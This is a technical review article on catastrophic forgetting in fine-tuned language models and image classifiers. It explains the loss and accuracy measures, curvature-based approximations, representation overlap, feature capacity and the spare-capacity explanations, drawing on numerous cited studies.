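# Forgetting during fine-tuning of large pretrained language models

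## What forgetting is and how it is measured

Forgetting is the drop in a neural network's performance on earlier data or tasks after it has trained on something else. Large language models are prone to it because they train in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a broad body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as medical questions or Python code. A model that improves at Python through fine-tuning often becomes somewhat worse at other things it could do before, and occasionally much worse.

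It is harder to explain why large models sometimes lose so little, since fine-tuning can alter every weight and small networks sometimes lose everything under the same treatment. Pretraining may arrange what a model stores so that new learning mostly doesn't interfere with it. Large models may also have spare capacity. Or fine-tuning may only suppress the use of knowledge, which stays in the weights even when it no longer appears in the model's answers. The first two explanations are especially hard to tell apart because either one would preserve old abilities.

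### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A table of embeddings turns each token into a vector of d numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function damps some of its entries, and another matrix shrinks it back to d numbers. Each block adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with the output embeddings, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The better a row lines up with the vector, the more probability its token gets.

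A model processes text mostly by multiplying vectors, called activations, by matrices of numbers, called weights. Training changes only the weights. There is no obvious place in the model where a single fact would be stored.

### The addition experiment

The problem is older than language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network arithmetic. The network first learned the seventeen sums that include a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. Then it trained on the seventeen sums that include a two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials the score was 1%, and by fifteen trials the network got none of the old sums right. People who learn a second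 list of word pairs after a first also forget some of the first, but gradually.

McCloskey and Cohen, and Ratcliff, who found much the same in other networks, attributed the forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights. Each weight stores a little of many sums, so the correction for 2+5 changes weights that also store 1+5. This is called superposed storage, and it means that changing the weights for one item can disturb the others. Researchers did not simply get rid of it because sharing weights also lets a network generalize to inputs it has never seen and keep working when some of its input is noise.

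According to the encyclopedia article *Catastrophic interference*, McCloskey and Cohen concluded that the interference was catastrophic when the network learned the two sets one after the other, but not when it learned them together. So the weights could probably have held both sets, and the interference came from learning them in sequence.

### Two measures, and how they disagree

Researchers mostly measure forgetting in language models by the rise in pretraining loss or by the fall in benchmark accuracy.

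Pretraining loss is a model's average prediction error on text like that used in pretraining. It is calculated on text the model has not trained on, by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and is measured in nats per token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If the loss rises by 0.1 after fine-tuning, the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability, in a geometric average; a rise of 0.5 means about 40% less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) uses this loss as a proxy for a model's general knowledge, which is reasonable as long as the pretraining text is diverse enough.

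In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 60 million parameters on computer code. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining, and by about 0.1 after pretraining with an optimizer designed to find flatter regions of the loss. They compared runs that had reached the same loss on the code, because a run can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. A fair comparison therefore measures the learning-forgetting trade-off, which is how much old performance a model loses for a given gain on the new task. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison with models the size of GPT-2 small. In those experiments, the rise in loss also depended heavily on the new data. For almost every optimizer, it was largest after fine-tuning on code or mathematics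 and smallest after fine-tuning on a dataset about music.

Benchmark accuracy is closer to what a user would notice: the share of test questions that a model gets right, usually multiple-choice ones. It has its own ways of misleading. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object to averages on the ground that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the average stands still. So they count the flips from right to wrong separately, and subtract the flips that lucky guessing would produce. Take four-option questions, a fall from 80% to 70%, and no flips in the other direction. One lucky hit for every three misses makes 6.7% of the first set of answers lucky. Their formula multiplies that by the later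 error rate of 30%, which gives 2 points of chance flips and leaves 8 points of forgetting. (Their own text puts the result at about 6, which the formula does not give.)

The two measures can give contradictory results for the same model. Suppose a test has four yes-or-no questions, and the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 1 on each. Fine-tuning changes the probability of the right answer as follows:

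| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Question 2 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Question 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Question 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average loss (nats) | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 25% |

The model's loss has improved because it is no longer so badly wrong on question 4, but its accuracy has fallen by two thirds because the probabilities of two correct answers slipped from just above one half to just below it. Loss can also get worse while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.60 and three wrong options 0.10 each, and fine-tuning divides all four by ten, with the rest of the probability going to words outside the test. The loss on that answer rises by 2.3 nats, but the score on a multiple-choice test that compares only the four options doesn't change.

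Both patterns turn up in real runs. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, taught three small language models to label the sentiment of short texts and then to sort news stories by topic, 18 runs in all. They split the loss on the old task into confusion, where the old answers get mixed up with each other, and leakage, where probability drains away to other tokens. Leakage rose in every run, while confusion fell in 16 of the 18. In two runs the total loss on the old task improved, and accuracy over the whole vocabulary fell anyway. Three other runs ended at 0% accuracy over the whole vocabulary; with the choice restricted to the old answers, the same three models scored 63%, 78% and 81%. Sentiment has only two labels here, so guessing would get about half, and 63% is no triumph. It is still a long way from zero. (The old task was itself a product of fine-tuning,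 so the loss in question is that of a labelling task and not pretraining loss.)

Some disagreements between studies, including over whether larger models forget less, may arise because the studies measure forgetting differently. Watts and colleagues use loss for their models of 20 to 150 million parameters and the fall in average benchmark score for their one-billion-parameter model.

Neither measure distinguishes knowledge the model has lost from knowledge it still has but no longer expresses. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction as one between fast suppression of behaviour and slow drift of representations. An older measure, relearning time, partly captures it. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had forgotten, and French reports that networks that failed every recall test could often relearn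 very quickly, though later work found deeper forgetting.

### A local formula for the damage

Write θ for the list of all the weights in a model, L for its pretraining loss, and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. For small changes,

L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀΔθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ.

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss at the pretrained weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Long pretraining should leave the weights near a place where the slope is close to zero, so the first term drops out:

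forgetting ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this approximation for small networks that learn tasks in turn. Watts and colleagues apply it to the pretraining loss of language models and rewrite it as half the squared length of the weight change times the curvature in the direction of that change. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and how sensitive the old loss is to movement in that direction. The second factor can outweigh the first. For example, a move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 nats along a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.00005 nats along one with curvature 0.01.

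Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to separate the two factors, how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves, using images of handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled differently for each task. They compared training settings that favour flat regions of the loss with settings that do not. Forgetting was 1.6 on their scale when they used the flat-favouring settings for both tasks, and 19.4 when they used them for neither. Dropping them for only the second task, which should mostly affect how far the weights move, gave 4.8. Dropping them for only the first task, which leaves the old loss more sharply curved, gave 12.5. They also note that the worst case, a move straight along the most curved direction, is unlikely if the new task is unrelated to the old one, because two unrelated directions in a space of very many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

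Watts and colleagues tested the formula on their 60-million-parameter models and found that it usually overestimates the loss after fine-tuning, so it serves better as a rough upper bound than as a forecast. Its predictions were close for gentle fine-tuning but became less accurate with higher fine-tuning learning rates and with more pretraining.

Dropping the slope also requires care. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) compared image networks that had learned their old task well with one that had only half learned it, reaching 78% accuracy. In the half-learned case, the old task's gradient was 0.94 times as large as the new task's, against 0.04 to 0.07 in the others, and the slope made up more than half of the estimated damage. The networks were tiny, but the problem probably carries over to large language models, because pretraining loss is an average and can be flat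 even when the loss on particular kinds of text is not. For example, the slopes for legal text and recipes may cancel in the average, but the slope for legal text would still affect scores on a benchmark that tests only law.

Fine-tuning can also move the weights too far for any local formula to hold. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured how small changes to the weights affect the right answer's lead over its closest rival. A linear model predicted the effects of new changes with correlations of 0.974 or more at a low learning rate, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it all failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest at which they had checked the linear model. The linear model covers single facts and has no curvature term, so these results don't directly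 test the quadratic formula. They do show that a model can be accurate near the starting weights and still fail to predict forgetting.

### One memory, two items

The formula does not explain what makes a direction sensitive. The simplest fully visible example is a single weight matrix W that serves as a memory, where multiplying an input vector by W gives the stored answer. According to *Perspectives in Memory Research*, the earliest network models of associative memory were roughly of this linear kind. They spread information over many connections and suffered from interference between stored items, especially related ones.

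Let the memory hold item A, so that the input a gives exactly the right output. Both a and the input b for a new item have length 1. Their overlap is the dot product a·b, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At present b gives the wrong output, and the output needs a correction e. The smallest weight change that supplies all of it is

ΔW = e bᵀ.

This moves the output for b by e, as it should. It also moves the output for a, by

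ΔW a = e (b·a).

The old answer shifts by the correction times the overlap. If the correction is one unit long, the answer for A is off by 0.8 when the overlap is 0.8, and by 0.1 when it is 0.1. The weight change is the same size in both cases, but the loss on A is sensitive to changes along the directions of the old inputs. With half the squared error as the loss, the damage is 0.32 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, 64 times less. The quadratic formula gives these numbers exactly for this memory.

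*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) approximates the forgetting caused by one layer of a language model as proportional to the average of ‖ΔW x‖², where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights and x is the layer's input activation on pretraining text. The approximation relies on strong simplifications, such as treating layers as independent, so it is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for measuring forgetting. Under this approximation, forgetting depends on representation overlap, the extent to which activations for old and new material point in the same directions.

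Adding dimensions lowers overlap even if the directions are random. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A network can also lower overlap without more dimensions by learning a better arrangement. In a plane, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.7, but a network can learn to place two inputs at right angles, where their overlap is zero.

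The difference shows once there are many new items. Suppose there are 25, each needing a correction of one unit, with no pattern to the corrections. If the inputs point in random directions, the small shifts in the answer for A add up to about √(25/d). That is 0.5 in 100 dimensions, which is serious damage, and 0.05 in 10,000 dimensions. But even in 100 dimensions there is no damage if the network places the 25 new inputs at right angles to a.

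Spare capacity is room for new information that a model can use without losing old information. Increasing the number of dimensions from 100 to 10,000 adds spare capacity. Storage is separable when new learning changes different weights or directions from those that old knowledge depends on. Size alone produces some separation, as the random case shows, so the claim worth testing is that pretraining reduces the overlap below what a model of the same size would have without it.

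There was early evidence that training can make representations overlap less. French had argued that catastrophic forgetting is largely a consequence of overlapping internal representations, and most early remedies reduced the overlap by design, which sometimes worsened generalization. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes how Hetherington instead trained the network beforehand on a large body of items of the same type as the ones to come. French reports that in domains with a lot of internal structure this eliminated catastrophic interference, and that representations closer to right angles emerged without being designed in. French also offers an explanation that does not depend on angles. After enough prior training, new items look much like familiar ones, so learning them does not disturb what the network already knows. In the linear memory, this would mean that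 the correction e is small even though the overlap remains high.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* attributes forgetting to a lack of capacity. On this account, the more parameters a model uses to memorize the new dataset, the fewer remain for the pretraining text.

Both may hold in the same model, and they are not independent, because separating new inputs from old items requires unused directions. Once old items fill all 100 directions of a 100-dimensional memory, no new input can be at right angles to every one of them, however well they are arranged. Longer pretraining could therefore improve the arrangement while leaving fewer unused directions.

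## The view that pretraining separates what a model stores

Pretraining could separate what a model stores because learning from broad data forces a network to distinguish a great many things. If so, increasing a model's size should reduce forgetting much more with pretraining than without it.

The best evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) trained networks on two tasks in sequence and measured how well they still performed the first.

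### Two image tasks in a row

They used eight networks. Three were vision transformers (5.7 to 86.7 million parameters), which cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The other five were ResNets (14 to 62.6 million parameters), an older design that slides small filters across the image. All eight first learned to classify the images in ImageNet21k, a collection of about 14 million images in some 26,000 categories.

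The main experiment used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Task A was to distinguish airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and Task B was to distinguish dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own output layer, so training on Task B did not change Task A's output layer, and any forgetting had to come from the layers that the tasks shared.

For a fair comparison, Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks on Task B at several learning rates and recorded the accuracy on both tasks many times during training. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the outer edge of the points is the forgetting frontier, which shows the best accuracy on Task B that a network can reach for a given accuracy on Task A.

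The frontier improved steadily with model size. The smallest vision transformer lost about 6.5% of its Task A accuracy while learning Task B, and the largest lost less than 0.5%. In an earlier study of the same kind of task sequence, a ResNet18 without pretraining lost close to 40%, which fell to 20% with a penalty on changes to important weights and to 5% with replay. The largest transformer therefore lost less accuracy without any method to reduce forgetting than the ResNet18 did with either one.

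Longer and more unusual task sequences gave similar results. The largest transformer learned ten tasks of ten categories each and lost an average of 1.8% per task, and 2.9% at worst. Larger models also forgot less when both tasks shared one output layer and only the pictures changed, for example from dolphins to whales under the label "aquatic mammals". Forgetting also decreased with size on pets, flowers, birds, cars, clip art and photographs of house numbers, though at very different rates.

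When Ramasesh and colleagues cut short the Task A training of pretrained ResNets, so that they were no more accurate than ResNets trained from scratch, the pretrained networks still forgot much less. This suggests that large pretrained networks forget less not only because they are better at Task A to begin with. Larger pretrained ResNets also forgot less than smaller ones, while size made no clear difference among those trained from scratch. Ramasesh and colleagues left transformers out of this comparison because a mid-sized one trained from scratch could not get past 75% on Task A, against more than 98% after pretraining. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) had also found that width hardly mattered without pretraining, although Mirzadeh and colleagues later found that wide networks do forget less.

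More pretraining also helped. Ramasesh and colleagues took snapshots of a transformer after 50,000 to 250,000 pretraining steps and found that the later ones had better frontiers. They saw no network or task sequence in which longer pretraining made the frontier worse. Even a transformer pretrained on one sixteenth of the images lost only about 3%. Larger ResNets also forgot less when pretrained with SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, so labels weren't essential.

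These results suggest that forgetting depends on more than the number of weights. Of two ResNets of the same size, the one already trained on millions of images forgets less.

### How much the representations overlap

Ramasesh and colleagues then looked for the reason in the activations of the last layer before the output. For two sets of images A and B, let K_AB be the matrix of dot products between the activations for every image in A and every image in B. The trace overlap is

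S_AB = Tr(K_AB K_ABᵀ) / √( Tr(K_AA K_AAᵀ) · Tr(K_BB K_BBᵀ) ).

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here equals the sum of the squares of all the dot products. So the formula compares the squared dot products between the sets with those inside each set. It gives 0 if the activations for every image in A are at right angles to those for every image in B, and 1 if all the activations point the same way. With one image in each set, it gives the square of the cosine, so an overlap of 0.8, as defined earlier for the linear memory, becomes a trace overlap of 0.64.

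After training on Task A, the trace overlap, averaged over pairs of categories from different tasks, was 0.907 in a ResNet101 trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one. Pretrained ResNets had lower overlap than those trained from scratch at every size. Overlap also fell with size in pretrained ResNets and transformers, but showed no clear decline in ResNets trained from scratch. Forgetting followed the same pattern.

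It is a good match, and Ramasesh and colleagues are careful to call it suggestive of a partial explanation. A rough calculation supports the caution. In the linear memory, the damage grows with the square of the dot product, and trace overlap is already built from squares. A fall from 0.907 to 0.466 would therefore cut the damage by about half if the corrections stayed the same size. Half is useful, but it wouldn't turn a severe loss into a negligible one. (Accuracy doesn't follow squared error closely enough for this to settle anything.)

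The corrections were probably smaller in larger networks. Another test froze all the pretrained layers and trained only a new output layer for Task A. The smallest transformer reached 76.8% this way, compared with 95.3% when all its layers could change. The largest reached 94.9%, compared with 99.4%. So the largest transformer's shared layers had little left to learn, which fits French's point that familiar material needs only small corrections.

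Matching the accuracy on Task A does not remove this difference, because networks that are equally accurate on Task A may still need to change by different amounts to learn Task B. The ResNets trained from scratch took 15,000 steps on each task, whereas the pretrained ones took about 500 or fewer. Pretraining changed both the overlap and the size of the correction, so the experiment can't show which change affected forgetting more.

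### The pretraining task itself

There is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to apply these results to language models. The forgetting in question is the loss of one fine-tuned task while learning another. People who fine-tune a language model mostly worry about what it learned in pretraining, and on that measure the image networks did much worse. In an appendix, Ramasesh and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet21k before and after fine-tuning:

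| | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Smallest transformer | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Largest transformer | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

The largest ResNet forgets little about airplanes when it is trained on trucks, but it loses more than half of its pretraining accuracy. Larger models still keep more of that accuracy, especially among transformers. The largest transformer kept 90% of its pretraining accuracy after training on CIFAR-10, compared with 68% for the smallest.

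House numbers, in the last column, did by far the most harm. This is odd under the overlap account, because they look nothing like most of ImageNet21k and so might be expected to use different directions and do little harm. The recipe for house numbers used learning rates two to three times as high, which may explain some of the harm. The size of the correction is again a likely reason too. With its layers frozen, a mid-sized transformer classified only 31% of the house numbers correctly, so the shared layers had a lot to learn.

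*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) predicts this pattern. It treats fine-tuning as reallocating a shared budget, so that patterns useful for the new task gain weight and patterns useful for unrelated tasks lose it. The model partly retains tasks that resemble the new one, because they share its patterns, and forgets orthogonal tasks most. In the linear memory, however, learning a new task does not affect orthogonal tasks at all. The predictions differ because the linear memory has no budget to reallocate and its input directions stay fixed while it learns. A deep network computes its own directions, and fine-tuning can change how it does so.

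Ramasesh and colleagues also ran one experiment on language models. They trained transformers with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), already pretrained on web text, for 1,500 steps on film reviews and then for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia. They made the second stage long to bring out forgetting, because the models were fairly robust to it. Larger models reached a higher best joint accuracy at predicting tokens in the two kinds of text.

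In the main image experiment, the average error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. Ramasesh and colleagues connect that rate with networks that have far more parameters than training examples, and they did not see it in the language models. The language-model experiment is weak evidence for separation because larger models predict both reviews and Wikipedia better from the start, so the joint score can improve even if forgetting stays the same. The researchers also did not measure overlap in these models or train any of them from scratch for comparison.

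### Why the middle is worst

If forgetting needs both overlap and a correction, a new task should cause the most forgetting when it is moderately similar to the old one. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021) reached this conclusion in the published version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* from results that seemed to conflict. A ResNet50 that had learned to recognize ten kinds of animal lost 8.9 points of accuracy on them after learning ten other animals, but 18.3 points after learning ten man-made objects, so the more similar task caused less forgetting. When the first task mixed animals and objects, the network instead forgot more of what resembled the new task. Learning new objects lowered its accuracy by 23.3 points on the old objects and 20.6 on the old animals. The difference between those two losses is within the error bars, but the same reversal appeared in their experiments on CIFAR-10.

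Their explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so its representations of any new task overlap heavily with those of the old one. The less similar task then does more harm because it needs larger corrections. A network trained on both objects and animals represents them separately, so the dissimilar task interferes less.

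They put this into a simple model in which only the last layer learns during the second task. (Their experiments had traced most of the forgetting to the later layers.) One training step then changes the output f for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′),

where η is the learning rate, the sum runs over the new examples x′, K(x, x′) is the dot product of the activations for x and x′, and the last factor is the correction that the new example calls for. This is the linear memory again: overlap times correction. If the two tasks are identical, the overlap is total but there is nothing to correct, so the network forgets nothing. If the tasks are at right angles, the corrections can be as large as they like. The harm lies in between.

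To test it, they blended images and labels from the two tasks in different proportions and used the blend as the second task. Forgetting was worst when about 10% to 20% of the blend came from the first task. (That follows the caption to their graph; their formula runs the scale the other way.)

They also changed the overlap deliberately. While a network learned to tell airplanes from cars, they added a third category, "other", filled with random pictures from classes outside both tasks. The network then represented the later animal task more differently from the first task, and it forgot less. This is probably the closest the early work comes to a causal test of the view, since pretraining on broad data resembles adding a very large "other" category. In the 2020 version, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu also rotated the second task's activations directly, and the network forgot less as these moved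 away from the first task's activations. They used a small network in which only the last layer learned, which is the case where the formula should hold.

### Single features

Trace overlap gives one number for a whole category of images. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) analyse single features instead. A feature here is a pattern in the input, such as the colour yellow, that a layer encodes as a direction in its activations. Each feature i has a vector φᵢ, whose length is how strongly the layer encodes the feature. Layers often hold more features than they have dimensions, so the vectors can't all be at right angles to each other.

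Allocated capacity measures how far a feature has a direction to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)².

The sum includes feature i itself, so C is 1 when no other feature overlaps with feature i and lower otherwise. For example, two features of length 1 each have a capacity of 1 if they are at right angles. If the cosine between them is 0.5, each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If they point in the same direction, each has a capacity of 0.5, and later layers cannot distinguish them.

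Capacity also depends on the vectors' lengths. If the cosine stays at 0.5 and the first vector shrinks to half its length, its feature's capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the other feature's capacity rises to 0.94. But if the two vectors are at right angles, shrinking one changes neither capacity.

New learning can therefore damage a feature by turning it toward other features, which Masip and colleagues call overlap, or by shrinking it while it shares directions with them, which they call fading. Later layers can't undo either kind of damage.

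Fine-tuning can also cause a milder kind of loss. The later layers extract a feature by comparing the activations with a readout vector, and fine-tuning can move the feature without moving the readout. Suppose two features at right angles both turn by 60 degrees in the same direction within their plane. They stay at right angles, so each keeps its full capacity of 1. But the old readout for the first feature now picks up only half of that feature's signal, plus 87% of the other feature's signal with its sign reversed. The network gives bad answers although it has lost no information, and a new readout repairs the damage completely.

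Older results suggest that much forgetting is repairable in this way. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu trained a ResNet on five categories and then on five others, and its accuracy on the first five fell from 77.1% to 59.2%. A new linear classifier, trained on the network's internal activations after the second round of training, brought accuracy back to 75.9%. The same procedure on an untrained network reached only 42%, so the new classifier alone doesn't explain the recovery.

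Masip and colleagues derive a best and a worst case from a toy model whose output is the dot product of a readout w with the sum of its active features. When the model trains on a second task, the vector of feature i moves by

Δφᵢ = −η · E[(ŷ − y) fᵢ] · w,

where fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, ŷ − y is the error in the output, and E is the average over the new data. (They write the average out in terms of correlations between features, but it comes to the same thing.) In the best case the new task never activates the old features. Then fᵢ is always zero and the old vectors stay where they are. In the worst case both tasks activate the same features but give them opposite meanings, so that something which counted in favour of an answer now counts against it.

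They then trained the toy model on five tasks in turn, with 80 features packed into 20 dimensions, and scored forgetting from 0 for none to 1 for total. Tasks with no features in common scored close to 0. Tasks that shared all their features scored 0.21 when the features kept their meaning and 0.33 when the meaning was reversed. The highest score, 0.36, came when the old features were active in the new task but irrelevant to it, since training then did not reward the model for keeping them. Almost all of the 0.21 came from the readouts. Training on a second task with the same features had lengthened their vectors, and the old readouts gave wrong outputs for the stronger signal.

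Here too, forgetting is lowest at the two ends and highest between them. The best case depends on a simplification in the toy model, where each feature vector is a separate set of numbers that can stay fixed while the others change. In a real network, the same earlier weights produce all the features. When Masip and colleagues added layers in front of the features, even tasks with nothing in common caused some forgetting. Weight decay, a common setting that keeps pulling weights toward zero, can also weaken features that the new task doesn't use.

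Masip and colleagues also tested the framework on a real network and found that overlap was not the main cause of forgetting. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two categories each and tracked its features with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that finds a common set of features in successive versions of a model. When each task had its own output layer, the important features of old tasks mostly faded, while their overlap with other features stayed about the same. Realigning the readout restored accuracy on the first task but did little for the others. Overlap played a larger part when all ten categories shared one output layer, a setup closer to a language model's. They call these results preliminary, and a crosscoder only approximates the features a network uses.

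### Strong features survive overlap

In a second toy study, *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from known features and trained a network to classify it through a layer too narrow to give every feature its own direction. They tracked each feature's strength R, which is the length of its vector, and its crowding S, which measures overlap as the sum of the other features' squared projections onto its direction.

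Features lost strength fastest when they were both weak and crowded. Strong features held steady even when many others shared their direction. Rarely active features ended up more crowded, but the network did not always forget them.

This fits the formula for allocated capacity better than it may seem to. In terms of R and S, the formula becomes

C = R² / (R² + S).

With a crowding of 0.25, a feature of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.5, one of strength 1 has 0.8, and one of strength 2 has 0.94. So pretraining could protect a piece of knowledge by encoding it strongly, without moving it away from anything else. Facts about a capital city that appears in a million documents might survive fine-tuning for this reason, while facts about an obscure village, stored in an equally crowded direction, are lost. This mechanism differs from separable storage, but the two would look much the same in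 the model's behavior.

The study has limits. Wasilewski and colleagues used replay throughout, so the network kept seeing some old data. Their tasks shared no features, and they measured the strength of features rather than the accuracy of answers. The equation they fitted to the changes in strength varied from run to run, although its main pattern stayed the same.

### Overlap in a language model

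Until recently, nearly all the evidence on overlap came from image classifiers, and most of it was correlational. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, varied the overlap directly in a language model. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that thousands of invented places lie in real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Two intermediate groups had names with one or two pieces replaced by parts of an identifier.

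Before any fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues measured the average cosine between the model's activations for each group and its activations for real cities. Then they taught the model 10,000 facts from each group and counted how many percentage points of accuracy it lost on facts it had known before:

| Invented places | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
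| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model learned all the new facts in every group, so a failure to learn doesn't explain why it sometimes forgot little. With a million new facts, it lost 39 points when they involved name-like places and no more than 4 when they involved random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues argue that if new facts simply pushed old ones out of a full store, the identifiers should have done so too, since they also take up room. The argument is good, but a model that can learn a million new facts while forgetting so little evidently had a lot of spare capacity.

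This is by far the strongest evidence that overlap causes forgetting in language models, but the size of the effect is harder to explain. Kaplan and colleagues model the network as a linear memory, in which forgetting of an old fact rises with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with it. The model correctly predicts the order of the four groups. But if the cosines are taken at face value, a million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45 have a total squared overlap of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places could not exceed 10,000 even if they overlapped perfectly. The identifiers should therefore have caused far more forgetting than the places, but they caused less. The account works only qualitatively, which is all Kaplan and colleagues claim for it.

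Inflated raw cosines in language models are probably part of the trouble. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) compares activations for school mathematics problems with activations for exam questions on other subjects, in Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE models. Most of the cosines are positive because the activations sit inside a narrow cone. Even unrelated texts therefore have overlapping activations, which may account for much of the 0.45. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) corrects for a similar effect when it measures overlap between stored facts, by first rescaling the activations so that directions common to most of them count for less. The paper still attributes the failure of repeated fact editing to overlap between facts, so any separation that pretraining provides is far from complete.

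Overlap isn't always harmful. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* concludes that it mainly determines how strongly one example affects another, and that other factors decide whether the effect is good or bad. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) links a larger overlap between the components that matter for two tasks to a larger loss on the task left out of fine-tuning, but it also reports cases where the other task benefited. For example, fine-tuning GPT-2 small on Yelp reviews raised its performance on film-review sentiment by 47%, and the important components for the two tasks overlapped by 45%. A model that kept everything at right angles would avoid interference but would also lose this benefit.

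The view that pretraining separates what a model stores is therefore at best half right. Pretraining evidently leaves random identifiers some distance from cities, but it also puts Bergadena close to Bergamo, and a model that did otherwise would be bad at guessing that an unfamiliar name belongs to a place. Real fine-tuning data is mostly about familiar kinds of things, so it looks more like Bergadena than like Loc_fcfb46ee. Kaplan and colleagues also started from pretrained models and did not measure how much of the distance between the groups pretraining had added. Names that share tokens would probably overlap somewhat in an untrained transformer too. That comparison exists for ResNet101, where the figure fell from 0.907 to 0.466, but the argument requires it for language models.

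## The view that large models have room to spare

According to the spare-capacity view, large models forget little mainly because pretraining leaves much of their capacity unused, so new learning has to displace old knowledge only when that capacity runs out. Pretraining evidently left much of the capacity unused in the Qwen model that learned a million random identifiers.

Marek, Cho and colleagues make the strongest case for this view in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). They trained small transformers from scratch, which let them choose each model's size and how much text it saw. They conclude that a model can't absorb anything new without overwriting something old when it is near saturation, meaning it has trained on so much data for its size that little spare capacity remains. A model with room to spare can learn new things without overwriting old ones, although ordinary fine-tuning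 often damages it anyway.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Marek and colleagues take the capacity of a modern language model to be 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The range comes from two studies that measured different things.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated storage capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. They drew the facts at random from fixed lists, so they could calculate exactly how much information the facts contained. For example, a birth date with 67,200 possible values contains about 16 bits, and a university from a list of 300 contains about 8. They then used each trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it could be storing. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes, provided each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training.

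With 100 exposures per fact, the figure fell to 1 bit. Adding seven junk tokens for every useful one, still at 100 exposures, cut the useful knowledge that models stored by a factor of 20. So a model may store few facts for its size because each appeared too few times in training, not because it has run out of capacity.

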